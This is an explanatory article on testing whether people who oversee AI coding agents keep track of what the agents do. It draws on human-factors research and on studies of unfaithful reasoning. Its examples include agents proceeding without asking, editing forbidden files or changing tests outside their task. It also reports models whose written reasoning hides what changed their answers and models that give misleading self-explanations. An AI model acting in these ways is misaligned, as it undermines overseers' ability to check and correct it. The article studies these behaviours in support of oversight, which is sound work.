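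| Performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefits of automation were more consistent than the losses. Of the nine experiments in which the automation broke down, five found people did worse after working with more automation, three found practically no relationship, and one found a slight improvement. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect, and two found a gain.

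The losses grew most when automation went from interpreting information to choosing an action. Among six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and her co-authors suggest that choosing actions helps people keep track of the situation, so they recommend that overseers who may have to take over keep some part in these choices. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. Onnasch's team also looked for the boundary after seeing the main results. That the boundary matters is a plausible hypothesis, but two experiments from one laboratory cannot establish it.

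Tau measures how consistently performance fell, but not by how much. An experiment in which people took a second longer to recover can count as much as one in which they lost control completely. The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only a change in the predicted direction. With a two-sided test, the p-value for performance after a breakdown would have been about .06, just above the conventional limit of .05.

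The meta-analysis counted some errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as signs of lost awareness. Its results for awareness and failure are therefore not fully independent, which is a further problem for anyone who wants to use awareness to predict failure.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Participants in most of the 18 experiments were students doing fairly simple tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same predictions on licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three followed operating procedures, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three higher degrees of automation. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open during a routine test. The fault came back during a later disturbance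 and again after an automatic reactor shutdown. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve quickly to keep the plant from losing coolant.

Crews with more automation did not handle the fault detectably worse, and their workload did not change as predicted. Their awareness scores increased, and the degree of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in those scores.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), replied that the study had not tested the claim, because the valve had failed, not the procedure system. A system that helps people manage faults may well help more when it does more, as long as it keeps working. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails.

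Endsley joined the dispute in 2024. She agreed with most of the criticisms but not the one about the valve, because many real automation failures begin in the equipment that the automation depends on. Wickens's own slides give a stuck hydraulic valve as an example of an automation failure. It still matters to an overseer whether the assistant is sound and a valve is stuck, or the assistant itself is giving wrong instructions.

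The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, the crew may have worked out things they had not understood when they needed to. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the questionnaire was developed from an eye-tracking method whose scores correlated with SACRI, the freeze probe for control rooms, with a magnitude of about 0.5. That correlation supports the eye-tracking method more than the questionnaire that replaced it.

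The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and his co-authors thought these reports deserved more weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Self-ratings are too unreliable to settle the disagreement.

The two sides also disagreed about statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that change across crews. The study could therefore have missed a loss that would matter in a real plant. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70), which makes a large effect less likely.

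Endsley also objected that a stuck valve would hardly have surprised crews after the first scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the solution had not become obvious, since crews varied substantially in whether they found it, when they applied it and how long they took. But a crew can expect a valve to stick and still not know what to do about it. The study is therefore better evidence about diagnosis and repair than about noticing an unexpected failure.

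In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion that designers of complex systems should not rely on the lumberjack effect. They had doubted the laboratory evidence before running this test. In an earlier reply to another critic, they argued that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, so results from one may not predict behaviour in the other.

Their experiment is good evidence against a large loss that appears in every setting, but only weak evidence that crews lose nothing, because it was small and measured awareness poorly. Endsley answers that more automation makes failures more probable, not certain, and that display design, training and competing tasks also affect the probability. This is reasonable, but it means that a company cannot tell from the degree of automation alone whether its overseers will cope.

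She also cites a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, and attributes 58% of them to pilots being out of the loop or losing awareness. The list shows that experienced professionals can lose track of complex systems, but it leaves out flights on which a crew lost track but recovered or never needed to intervene, so we can't use it to estimate how often lost awareness leads to an accident.

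### From a correlation to a person

To judge an individual, a tester needs to know how strongly awareness scores correlate with performance. The usual starting point is Endsley's average correlation for SAGAT, .459.

That figure is probably too high. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that it averages only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. The median study in their data had 24 participants. At that size, a correlation has to reach about .34 to be significant in a one-sided test, and about .27 to be nearly significant. An average of such results will therefore be well above zero even if the true correlation is zero.

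When the researchers included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, the average fell to .29. A larger meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) found an average of .26 across 678 results from 77 papers. Individual results could plausibly range from −.15 to .60, so the average is of little use for predicting the result in a particular job.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis by Yuan and colleagues, combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. The results covered both what influences awareness and how awareness relates to performance. The paper describes the association with performance as moderate, a word researchers often use for correlations of around .3. This fits the lower estimates better than .46, but the word is too vague to show which estimate is right.

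*Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), a defence of the field's concepts, disputes the claim that awareness and performance are only weakly correlated. Endsley originally argued that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. This is reasonable, since knowing which files an agent has changed should not predict how fast a developer types. But researchers have to decide which kinds of awareness are relevant to which measures before they see the results. If they choose the pairs by statistical significance, they will find support for the theory whether or not it is true.

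Suppose that awareness and performance both follow bell curves and that their joint distribution is bivariate normal, the standard model for two correlated measures. If their correlation is r, the chance that someone in the lower half on awareness is also in the lower half on performance is

½ + arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. For r = .46, arcsin(r) is about 0.478, and the chance is 0.5 + 0.478/3.142 ≈ 65%. A coin toss would give 50%.

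Testers usually worry about the worst performers, not everyone below average. The last column of the table shows how many of the people in the lowest tenth on awareness would also be in the lowest tenth on performance.

| Correlation | Lower half on awareness who are also in the lower half on performance | Lowest tenth on awareness who are also in the lowest tenth on performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no relationship) | 50% | 10% |
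| .26 (all results from 77 papers) | 58% | 20% |
| .29 (all results from 38 papers) | 59% | 21% |
| .46 (mostly significant results) | 65% | 30% |
| .60 (top of the plausible range) | 70% | 39% |

Suppose a company wants to find the ten of its 100 developers who would handle a failure worst, and it removes the ten with the lowest awareness scores from overseeing AI. With a correlation of .46, it would find three of the ten and wrongly remove seven others. With .29, it would find two. Either result is better than choosing at random, which would find one, but the company would find the decision hard to defend to the developers who lost the work.

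Awareness may be more strongly related to performance than these figures suggest, because unreliable tests weaken correlations. If the awareness and performance scores each had a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of .29 would correspond to a true correlation of .29/√(0.7 × 0.7) ≈ .41. Longer and better tests would bring the observed correlation closer to the true one. Until then, the company has to make decisions using its current scores, which are the ones the table describes.

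The bell-curve model could also miss a threshold. Perhaps a developer who knows 80% of what the agent is doing takes over about as well as one who knows 95%, but one who knows less than 30% almost always fails. A single correlation would then understate the risk of failure for people with very low awareness scores. A tester can check for a threshold by plotting takeover results against awareness scores, provided that enough people with very low scores take part.

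### Why the same score can compare displays

A measure that works poorly for judging individuals can still work well for comparing two displays, because most of the differences between individuals cancel out in a group average. If a new display raises awareness scores by 0.4 standard deviations on average, a study with about 100 people per display has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

The effect on performance may be much smaller. If a correlation of .29 reflected only the effect of awareness on performance, the new display would improve performance by 0.4 × .29 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations. Detecting this directly would take almost 1,200 people with each display. Awareness scores are therefore attractive to designers, because a study of ordinary size can detect a difference in them that it would miss in the performance data.

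A designer who relies on awareness scores alone can end up with a display that improves those scores and little else. The correlation between awareness and performance comes from differences between people, and skilled people may do well on both without one causing the other. Bakdash and colleagues warn that interventions that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. A team can use awareness scores to narrow ten designs to two, then compare those two in takeover tests.

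Direct evidence on failures is more useful when it exists. Wickens summarises 15 studies of automation transparency, which means showing people how the automation works or why it recommends something. Twelve found that transparency reduced the harm from an automation failure, and none found that it increased it. This gives designers a good reason to try a more transparent display, but it doesn't identify which users will still fail.

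### One person at different moments

An alarm for overseers would have to detect when somebody who normally copes has lost track of what the system is doing. Correlations between people cannot show whether a measure does this. If Ana usually scores 80% on awareness questions and Ben 60%, and Ana also handles more failures successfully, the scores predict which of them is better at intervening. They don't show that Ana is more likely than usual to mishandle a failure on an afternoon when she scores 70%.

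*Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management* (Loft, Jooste and colleagues, 2018) tested both relationships. Participants monitored displays in a simulated submarine and tracked other vessels in relation to their own ship and landmarks. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT and asked participants to rate their workload during the task.

People with higher awareness scores performed better than people with lower ones. But a change in a person's score did not detectably predict how well that person performed next. A change in workload rating did predict this, with people performing worse after rating their workload higher than before.

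This result fits poorly with a theory in which awareness changes from minute to minute and gives people the knowledge they need for what comes next. Noise may explain it, because a single freeze has room for only a few questions, and one lucky guess can move the score more than a real change in awareness does. The questions may also have been about vessels that did not matter for the next decision. Loft and colleagues call for more research and do not conclude that changes in awareness are irrelevant. Until someone shows otherwise, a sudden drop in a developer's score is weak evidence that the developer is about to miss something.

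Their result makes workload the more promising trigger for an alarm, at least in this task. Workload ratings still can't replace questions about the situation, because a developer who hasn't noticed a problem may feel no strain.

Even an alarm that detected lost awareness fairly well would often give false warnings, because dangerous moments are rare. As an invented example, suppose a developer answers 1,000 permission prompts, and at 20 of them is about to approve a harmful command after losing track of the agent. An alarm goes off at 60% of these 20 prompts and at 20% of the other 980. It gives 12 correct warnings and 196 false ones, so only about 6% are correct. Most developers would probably start dismissing such an alarm within a day. It would be more useful if each warning interrupted the developer only briefly, for instance by showing a short summary of recent changes instead of locking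 them out.

### The same task on a screen and on foot

A correlation found in a simulator may also not hold in the real job. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people guard computer servers in two campus buildings with help from patrolling robots. Half worked on foot in the real buildings, and half worked in an on-screen virtual copy, where they moved at their own measured walking speed. Participants had to interrupt people posing as hackers and keep the servers from overheating. The researchers paused each 15-minute trial four times and asked two awareness questions each time.

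Average awareness and performance did not differ significantly between the two versions. In the virtual version, people with higher awareness did better at stopping hackers (β = 0.715, p = .016) and at preventing overheating (β = 0.683, p = .029), where β is a regression coefficient that shows how performance changed with awareness. In the real buildings, neither relationship was significant (β = −1.849, p = .098 for hackers, and β = 0.197, p = .569 for overheating).

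Dallas and colleagues suggest that people used different strategies on the screen and in the real buildings. On the screen, many patrolled and tried to predict where the next problem would occur, which requires awareness. In the real buildings, most stayed in the monitoring room and waited for a problem, so their results depended largely on how fast they could get to the right room.

This explanation makes sense, but the estimates are uncertain. Each version had only 14 participants, and most of them performed well, which left little variation in performance for awareness to explain. The extreme coefficient of −1.849 may mean that the statistical model could not reliably separate the effect of awareness from those of the other factors. The researchers also analysed the two versions separately, and a significant result in only one does not establish that the groups differ. With so few people,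 the true relationships could be similar.

Based on this explanation, a tester can check whether awareness is what limits performance in the job at hand. Someone who knows which server is under attack will still lose it if the walk there takes too long. Likewise, a developer may understand that an agent is about to delete past orders and still fail to prevent it, because the stop command takes effect only after the current step. Awareness scores would predict very little in that workplace until someone fixed the stop command.

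## What carries over to learned models with opaque internals

Testing whether awareness limits performance requires someone who knows the right answers to the awareness questions. The designers of a flight simulator or the simulated space capsule know them because they wrote the rules. A coding agent's behaviour comes from training, and even its developers cannot tell from its internals why it took a particular action. The classical measures still partly work on such a system, to the extent that their assumptions hold.

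| The measures assume that | What survives | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| An answer key exists | Questions about what the agent did | Questions about why it did it |
| The overseer has evidence independent of the automation | Files, logs, and tests that people wrote | The agent's summaries, ticks and reasoning |
| Testers know how the system fails | Catch rates for known faults | Conclusions about faults nobody has seen |
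| Reliability is stable | A checking rate for one version and one kind of task | Carrying a good record over to a new version |
| The overseer could do the task unaided | Tests of stopping the agent and restoring the work | Tests of finishing the work by hand |

The answer key matters most, because a tester without one cannot score any question about the situation.

### What the logs can answer

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to AI systems that explain their behaviour. People need to know what the system did or decided (level 1), why (level 2), and what it will do next or would do if circumstances changed (level 3). They suggest using goal-directed task analysis to choose questions that test this knowledge, and asking them during freezes, as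 in SAGAT.

The web-shop agent's log and plan show what it did and what it intends to do next. No record shows what it would do in other circumstances, but a tester can create them and watch. It is harder to find out why the agent acted as it did. A log can show that the agent read the order history, ran a search and then edited the file, but not whether it had lost track of the instruction to leave that file alone or had treated the edit as a necessary exception.

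The framework's example avoids this difficulty. An engineer supervises a planetary rover that explores according to a learned policy. The sample questions cover how full the battery is, how much power the rover needs to reach its next stop, and whether the battery will last for the journey and the scientific work there. All three have right answers, but none is about why the policy chose that stop. Sanneman and Shah count goals, constraints and the influence of particular inputs as answers to "why", but for a learned policy, someone has to establish what these are before a tester can score anyone's knowledge of them.

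### Why the agent's own account cannot be the key

An agent will usually give a reason for its behaviour if someone asks, and many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers have tested this reasoning by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

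*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young also cites a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages are inexact, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

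Suppose a tester still graded overseers against the stated reasoning of a model at the bottom of Young's range. On questions like these, an overseer who always knew the real cause of the model's answer would score about 40%, while one who repeated the model's account would score 100%.

Overseers who read only the agent's final message will learn even less. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler possibility is that answers are shorter than the reasoning and omit much of it.

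Reasoning can also mention a relevant consideration without showing how much it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps in mathematical reasoning. They stopped a model after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about possibly having made an error. One had no effect on the probability of reaching the original answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged importance from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best accuracy possible given the measurement noise. The tested models were small, so the gap may differ for the models behind coding agents. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't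 Say So* (2026) covers a related problem, in which the written reasoning influences an answer but the model fabricates an explanation when asked about it.

Models are no better at predicting what they would do in other situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure and breaking a policy while using tools. They then correlated the predictions with the measured behaviour.

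| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Models' forecasts of their own behaviour relied mostly on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. The forecasts also gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for the model itself than for a generic agent. Larger models were not detectably better at forecasting their own behaviour.

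There is evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

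gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, the gain is 0.05/0.25 = 20%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same decisions, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

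This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's results, because they asked for general forecasts, whereas Mayne and colleagues asked for explanations of a decision just made and tested them on closely similar cases. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. With the sexes reversed, it swerved. An overseer who had learned the stated principle would have predicted the opposite. So an explanation can be unfit as an answer key even if it is useful evidence for an overseer.

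People may also benefit less from explanations than models do. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With 700 predictions in each condition, a two-point gain could easily be due to chance. This resembles the result of the web-agent study, in which a new display made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

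### When a "why" question does have an answer

Engineers can sometimes build a learned system so that the reasons for its choices are known. Shah later worked on one such method, described in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026). The car's planner is a neural network that scores 146 possible paths and picks the best one. The researchers replaced its last layer with two new ones. One estimates how strongly the scene matches concepts that people understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and the other scores each path using only those estimates. The concepts therefore determine the choice, and a tester can use them as the answer key for a "why" question.

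On a test track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" when no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place.

The researchers then gave a SAGAT-style test to 100 people who watched recordings from public roads. Half saw the concepts, and the others saw information about the car's movement. When the car's behaviour was surprising, the concepts raised scores for perception by 1.29 standard deviations, for comprehension by 1.00 and for prediction by 0.61. If the scores follow bell curves, a random person who saw the concepts would outscore a random person who didn't about 82%, 76% and 67% of the time. The concepts helped least with prediction, which an overseer needs to act early. Some of the gain in comprehension may have come from reading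 the answer to the "why" question off the display, which more or less stated it.

When the network reported a concept, it was correct only 23% of the time on average, so the display is a guide to what drives the planner, not to what is on the road. It also does not explain why the network mistook an empty stretch of track for a stopped vehicle. For one concept, closeness to another vehicle, the track tests used a simpler design in which the concepts ran alongside the planner without determining its decisions. Kenny and colleagues expect the method to extend to other kinds of model, but they tested it on a single driving planner with eight to ten concepts, and explaining a coding agent's decisions would require a much longer list.

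### Asking the overseer to predict the model

A tester can ask the overseer to predict what the model will do in a new case, then run the case and check the prediction against what the model does. This works even when nobody can explain the model's behaviour.

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) combined such a quiz with freeze probes. Sixty people each flew one aircraft in a surveillance game while an AI agent flew another. Beforehand, a third of them read a six-page description of the agent, a third practised with it, and the rest only learned how to give it commands. The game froze 12 times over four rounds for a total of 48 questions about the two aircraft's positions and damage. At the end, participants answered three questions about what the agent would do in a given scene.

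| Group | Quiz score, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Read the description | 1.85 |
| Practised with the agent | 1.84 |
| Commands only | 1.50 |

The differences were not significant (p = .37), and situation-awareness scores were similar in all three groups. The preparation may still have taught people something, because with only three questions per person, a study would need about 80 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.35. The unprepared group averaged 1.5, which is what guessing would give if every question had two options, like the one illustrated in the paper.

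The freeze probes could not detect whether people could predict what the agent would do in a new situation. The agent gave priority to a quarter of the map only if it held at least seven more targets than the next-fullest quarter. When asked in the quiz what the agent would do if the difference was six, only 45% of those who had read the description answered correctly, although they presumably knew as well as anyone where the aircraft were. A tester therefore needs to ask about both the current situation and how the agent would respond to a new one.

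The agent in this experiment followed fixed rules, so its code contained the right answers. With a learned model, the tester has to find them by experiment:

1. Write situations that the overseer has not seen but that could arise in the job.
2. Ask the overseer how often the agent will take a particular action in each.
3. Run the agent many times in each situation, in a disposable copy of the project, because the same model can act differently on the same input.
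4. Compare the overseer's predictions with the results, and with the predictions of somebody who knows AI agents in general but not this one.

The comparison in step 4 is necessary because models often behave alike. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average behaviour of other models predicted a given model's behaviour fairly well, so an overseer could score well while knowing nothing specific about the agent. The overlap depends on the behaviour. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in which subjects a model found difficult was specific to that model, compared with about 97% of the reliable variation in tests of whether agents broke a policy. Questions about rule-breaking are therefore a better test of whether an overseer knows a particular agent.

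The choice of situations also affects the score. Before seeing any explanation, Hong and Roth's volunteers correctly predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers when the follow-up question changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", but 36% when it changed an assumption behind the question. Many had guessed that the model would repeat its first answer. Situations that differ too much from anything the overseer has seen can make the score too low, because a wrong prediction may reflect ignorance of some unrelated fact. To avoid this, Mayne and colleagues used real cases that differed from the original in at most two features.

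Scoring should test whether people predict the right levels of a behavior as well as the right order. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions for empathy correlated at 0.68 with the measured trait, but participants consistently misjudged its strength. An overseer who knows that an agent is more likely to overstep in one situation than in another, but thinks overstepping is ten times rarer in both than it really is, will check far too little.

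### A worked example, before and after an update

Suppose a tester describes five situations to the web-shop developer and asks how often the agent will go ahead without asking in each. A colleague who uses a different agent also makes predictions. The tester then runs the developer's agent 20 times in each situation, and again when the supplier releases a new version. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Developer | Colleague | Current version | New version |
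|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test outside the task fails | 60% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| A software package is missing | 90% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| The server rejects the agent's login | 10% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| The database lacks a column | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| A comment in a file forbids changes | 0% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Average error, in points** | | | Developer 8, colleague 18 | Developer 16, colleague 10 |

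With the current version, the developer's error is 8 points and the colleague's is 18, so the developer's gain over the colleague is 1 − 8/18 = 56%. An error of 8 points is about as low as anyone could get. Each observed rate comes from only 20 runs, so even someone who knew the true rates would miss the observed ones by about seven points on average.

After the update, the developer predicts the agent's behavior less accurately than a colleague who has never used it. The developer has forgotten nothing. Most of the increase in error comes from the first situation, where the old agent usually repaired the failing test and the new one usually asks. This mistake is harmless because the developer expects more overstepping than occurs. If the agent had instead gone from usually asking to usually repairing the test, the developer would be trusting it to ask when it no longer does.

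The tester can detect this without using the developer's time, by rerunning the situations on the new version and rescoring the old predictions. A larger error means that the old score no longer applies. The developer may have noticed the change since making those predictions, so only a new set of questions can show whether they are still wrong. Even small amounts of training can make predictions out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour to improve their self-predictions, the training changed the behaviour, so the self-predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training.

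A real test would need more than five situations. We also don't yet know whether people who predict a system well oversee it well. Kenny and colleagues found that people whose understanding of the car improved also predicted its behavior better, but neither they nor Bowers and colleagues tested whether the better predictors intervened more successfully.

### Evidence that does not come from the agent

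In the space capsule, a participant could always check the aid's diagnosis against readings that the aid had not produced. The overseer of a coding agent can similarly check its claims against the files, the record of commands and any tests that people wrote. A measure of checking can still count whether the overseer opened these. It should not give the same credit for reading the agent's summary or the to-do items it ticked off, since these repeat the claims being checked.

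In some jobs, the AI's written reasoning is almost all the overseer has available in time. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a technician on a submarine who monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices while also tracking other vessels. An AI system investigates unusual events on the network and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review, faster than anyone can read it. When the technician is busy, the proposed system would show only the riskiest step of the reasoning. Given the findings of Du and colleagues, it may be hard to tell from the text which step that is. Conklin and colleagues also cite a long-term study of analysts in a working security centre, which recommended that AI tools show evidence instead of recommendations. Showing evidence would let a tester measure whether the technician examined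 the network data, which is closer to what the Berlin group measured.

Watching the system's behaviour is independent evidence too, but it can mislead. In the tests by Kenny and colleagues, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist because a separate emergency system braked each time. The engineers had not set up the planner to receive information about cyclists, and it chose paths that would have hit them. An observer would naturally have concluded from the stops that the planner could detect bicycles. The driver became more cautious after noticing that the display's value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%.

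### Faults that nobody has thought of

The researchers knew all nine malfunctions that the capsule could develop, but nobody has such a list for a learned model. Testers can still plant faults to see whether an overseer catches the kinds of error they know about, which is why the low catch rates with coding agents are informative. Planted faults reveal little about new kinds of error, and a tester cannot list the checks needed for a fault that nobody has imagined.

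The traffic cone is a good example. An engineer inventing faults for a self-driving car would probably think of a missed pedestrian or a misread sign, not a car that stops at one spot because the place resembles scenes with a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues found this event by driving until the car did something surprising, then used recordings of similar events as test material. Testers of coding agents can do the same by collecting errors from real sessions. They can test overseers on the older kinds of error first, then on the most recent kinds. The drop in the catch rate from the first test to the second would roughly show how well people cope with unfamiliar errors. It would still leave out errors that everybody has missed, since these never enter the collection.

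### Reliability that changes

In the earlier example, a developer needed about 38 working days of sound database changes before it made sense to stop checking them. If the supplier releases a new version every 40 working days and the developer restarts the count each time, they can stop checking for only about the last two days of each version. Starting from zero may be too strict, because a new version usually resembles the old one. But the developer cannot know how much of the old record still applies without checking the new version.

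Reliability also varies between tasks. A model that changes its decision when the sexes in a moral dilemma are reversed may also treat two database changes differently for reasons a developer would never consider. It is therefore safest to set a dated checking standard for each model version and kind of task.

Changing reliability may have one benefit, since people in the 1993 flight simulation monitored better when the system's reliability varied. Conklin and colleagues draw on this finding when they propose requiring the operator to review a sample of cases that the system would otherwise handle alone. These reviews don't change the system's reliability, so they don't reproduce the conditions of the experiment, but they supply verified cases for estimating how often the system errs and keep the operator in practice.

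How much checking a person can manage also changes from moment to moment. Conklin and colleagues would estimate this from data the submarine already records, with no sensors attached to anyone. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high workload, and the system would hold back its less important alerts. A separate estimate of the risk of attack would lower the threshold for showing alerts again when the submarine is connected to outside networks. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming a technician for missing alerts during an emergency, but it is only a design. The researchers present its central claim, that such data predict how well people review, as a hypothesis.

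### Work that the overseer could not do

A takeover test assumes that the overseer could do the work if they understood the situation. This holds for a safety driver, but it often fails for developers using an agent in a programming language they do not know and for anyone supervising a system that makes thousands of decisions a minute.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes this kind of supervision as being "on the loop". The person isn't expected to prevent an error, but may be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves afterwards. A takeover test can be adapted to this role. The web-shop developer would pass by stopping the agent, preventing further loss, restoring the last sound version and giving a correct account of the damage to somebody who can repair it. The tester should report this as a test of containment. A company that needs someone to finish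 the work without AI has to test for that ability separately.

### Whether the analogy holds

The National Academies apply situation awareness to AI with few reservations. Their report relies heavily on Endsley's research and treats people's awareness of AI systems as critical for overseeing them. It recommends that researchers consider awareness of the system's status, goals, progress, confidence and abilities, the validity of its data, and what it is about to do. Endsley's later framework, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, divides what people need to know into awareness of the task, the agent and the teamwork between them. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* objects that the National Academies' requirements cover only the human side. The National Academies' report does list an AI system's awareness of its human teammates as a research topic, and the human side is the relevant one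 for testing an overseer.

A tester can find an answer key for most of the items on that list. The list leaves out the agent's reasons, for which an answer key is hardest to find.

The argument against the extension is that learned models are opaque and their behaviour changes, so the analogy with aircraft automation fails. A pilot's awareness depends on a picture of the current situation, which changes by the second, and a mental model of how the aircraft works, which the National Academies describe as "more static and general". Pilots can learn an autopilot's modes in training and rely on that knowledge for years. Developers build their mental model of an agent mostly from experience, without a rulebook, and it can become wrong overnight. Passi and Singh's point about discretion adds to the difficulty, because an overseer who has delegated judgement needs to know how the agent tends to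 use it.

This objection is convincing for a person's mental model of the system but much less so for their awareness of the current situation. Whether an agent has edited a forbidden file is as definite a fact as an aircraft's altitude, and freeze probes can test a person's knowledge of either. The National Academies' position is similar, since they call for research that treats learning systems separately from static ones.

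People also had trouble understanding automated systems before learned models. Sanneman and Shah note that situation awareness first attracted attention when automation spread through cockpits and pilots needed help following what their aircraft were doing. Their framework covers systems whose rules are readable in principle but too complex for users to understand. In the experiment by Bowers and colleagues, four of the 20 unprepared participants described the agent as a black box, although it followed a few simple rules. The stall warning on flight 447 stopped because of a rule about speeds below 60 knots, but that rule didn't help a crew with seconds to work out what was happening.

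But a person had written that rule, so investigators could find it afterwards, instructors could teach it, and a tester could put it in an answer key. To learn why the self-driving car had stopped on an empty track, the engineers had to remove the traffic cone and see whether the car stopped again.

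## Running the measurements in daily work and acting on them

People approve an agent's requests every day, even when nobody can explain why it acts as it does, and somebody has to decide whether they catch enough of its mistakes. Most of the tests described so far come from experiments that lasted an hour or two. A team that supervises agents all year has to fit the tests around its work and repeat them without people recognizing them as tests. It should also decide in advance what to do if the results are bad.

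### A schedule

Planted faults are suitable for continuous use because each one takes a reviewer a minute or so and arrives in the middle of real work. Freeze probes need a simulated session, and a takeover test takes two hours, so a team can run these only from time to time. A reasonable schedule for a team of twelve might look like this:

| When | Measure | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Catch rate on planted faults, false-alarm rate, time from a fault to its repair | Follow the team's performance |
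| Every three months | Freeze probes in a simulated session, review of defects that surfaced later | Find out what reviewers do not know or did not catch |
| Twice a year | Takeover test | Find out whether reviewers can repair the damage |
| After each new version of the agent | Predictions of its behaviour, rescored | Find out whether reviewers' knowledge is out of date |
| In the background | Approval rates, review times, self-ratings | Decide where to look more closely |

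If the team freezes the work of each of its twelve members three times, it gets 36 answers to each question. A score of 70% then has a margin of error of at least 15 points. That is still precise enough to detect when most reviewers do not know which requirements have no test.

The review of later defects follows a proposal in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). A company takes a random sample of AI-generated work and records whether a person reviewed each item, which defects were found afterwards, how severe they were and how long they took to find. Unlike tests with planted faults, this review covers real ones. But an increase in defects could mean that either the agent or the reviewers have become worse. If reviewers still catch planted faults at the same rate, the agent is more likely to be the cause.

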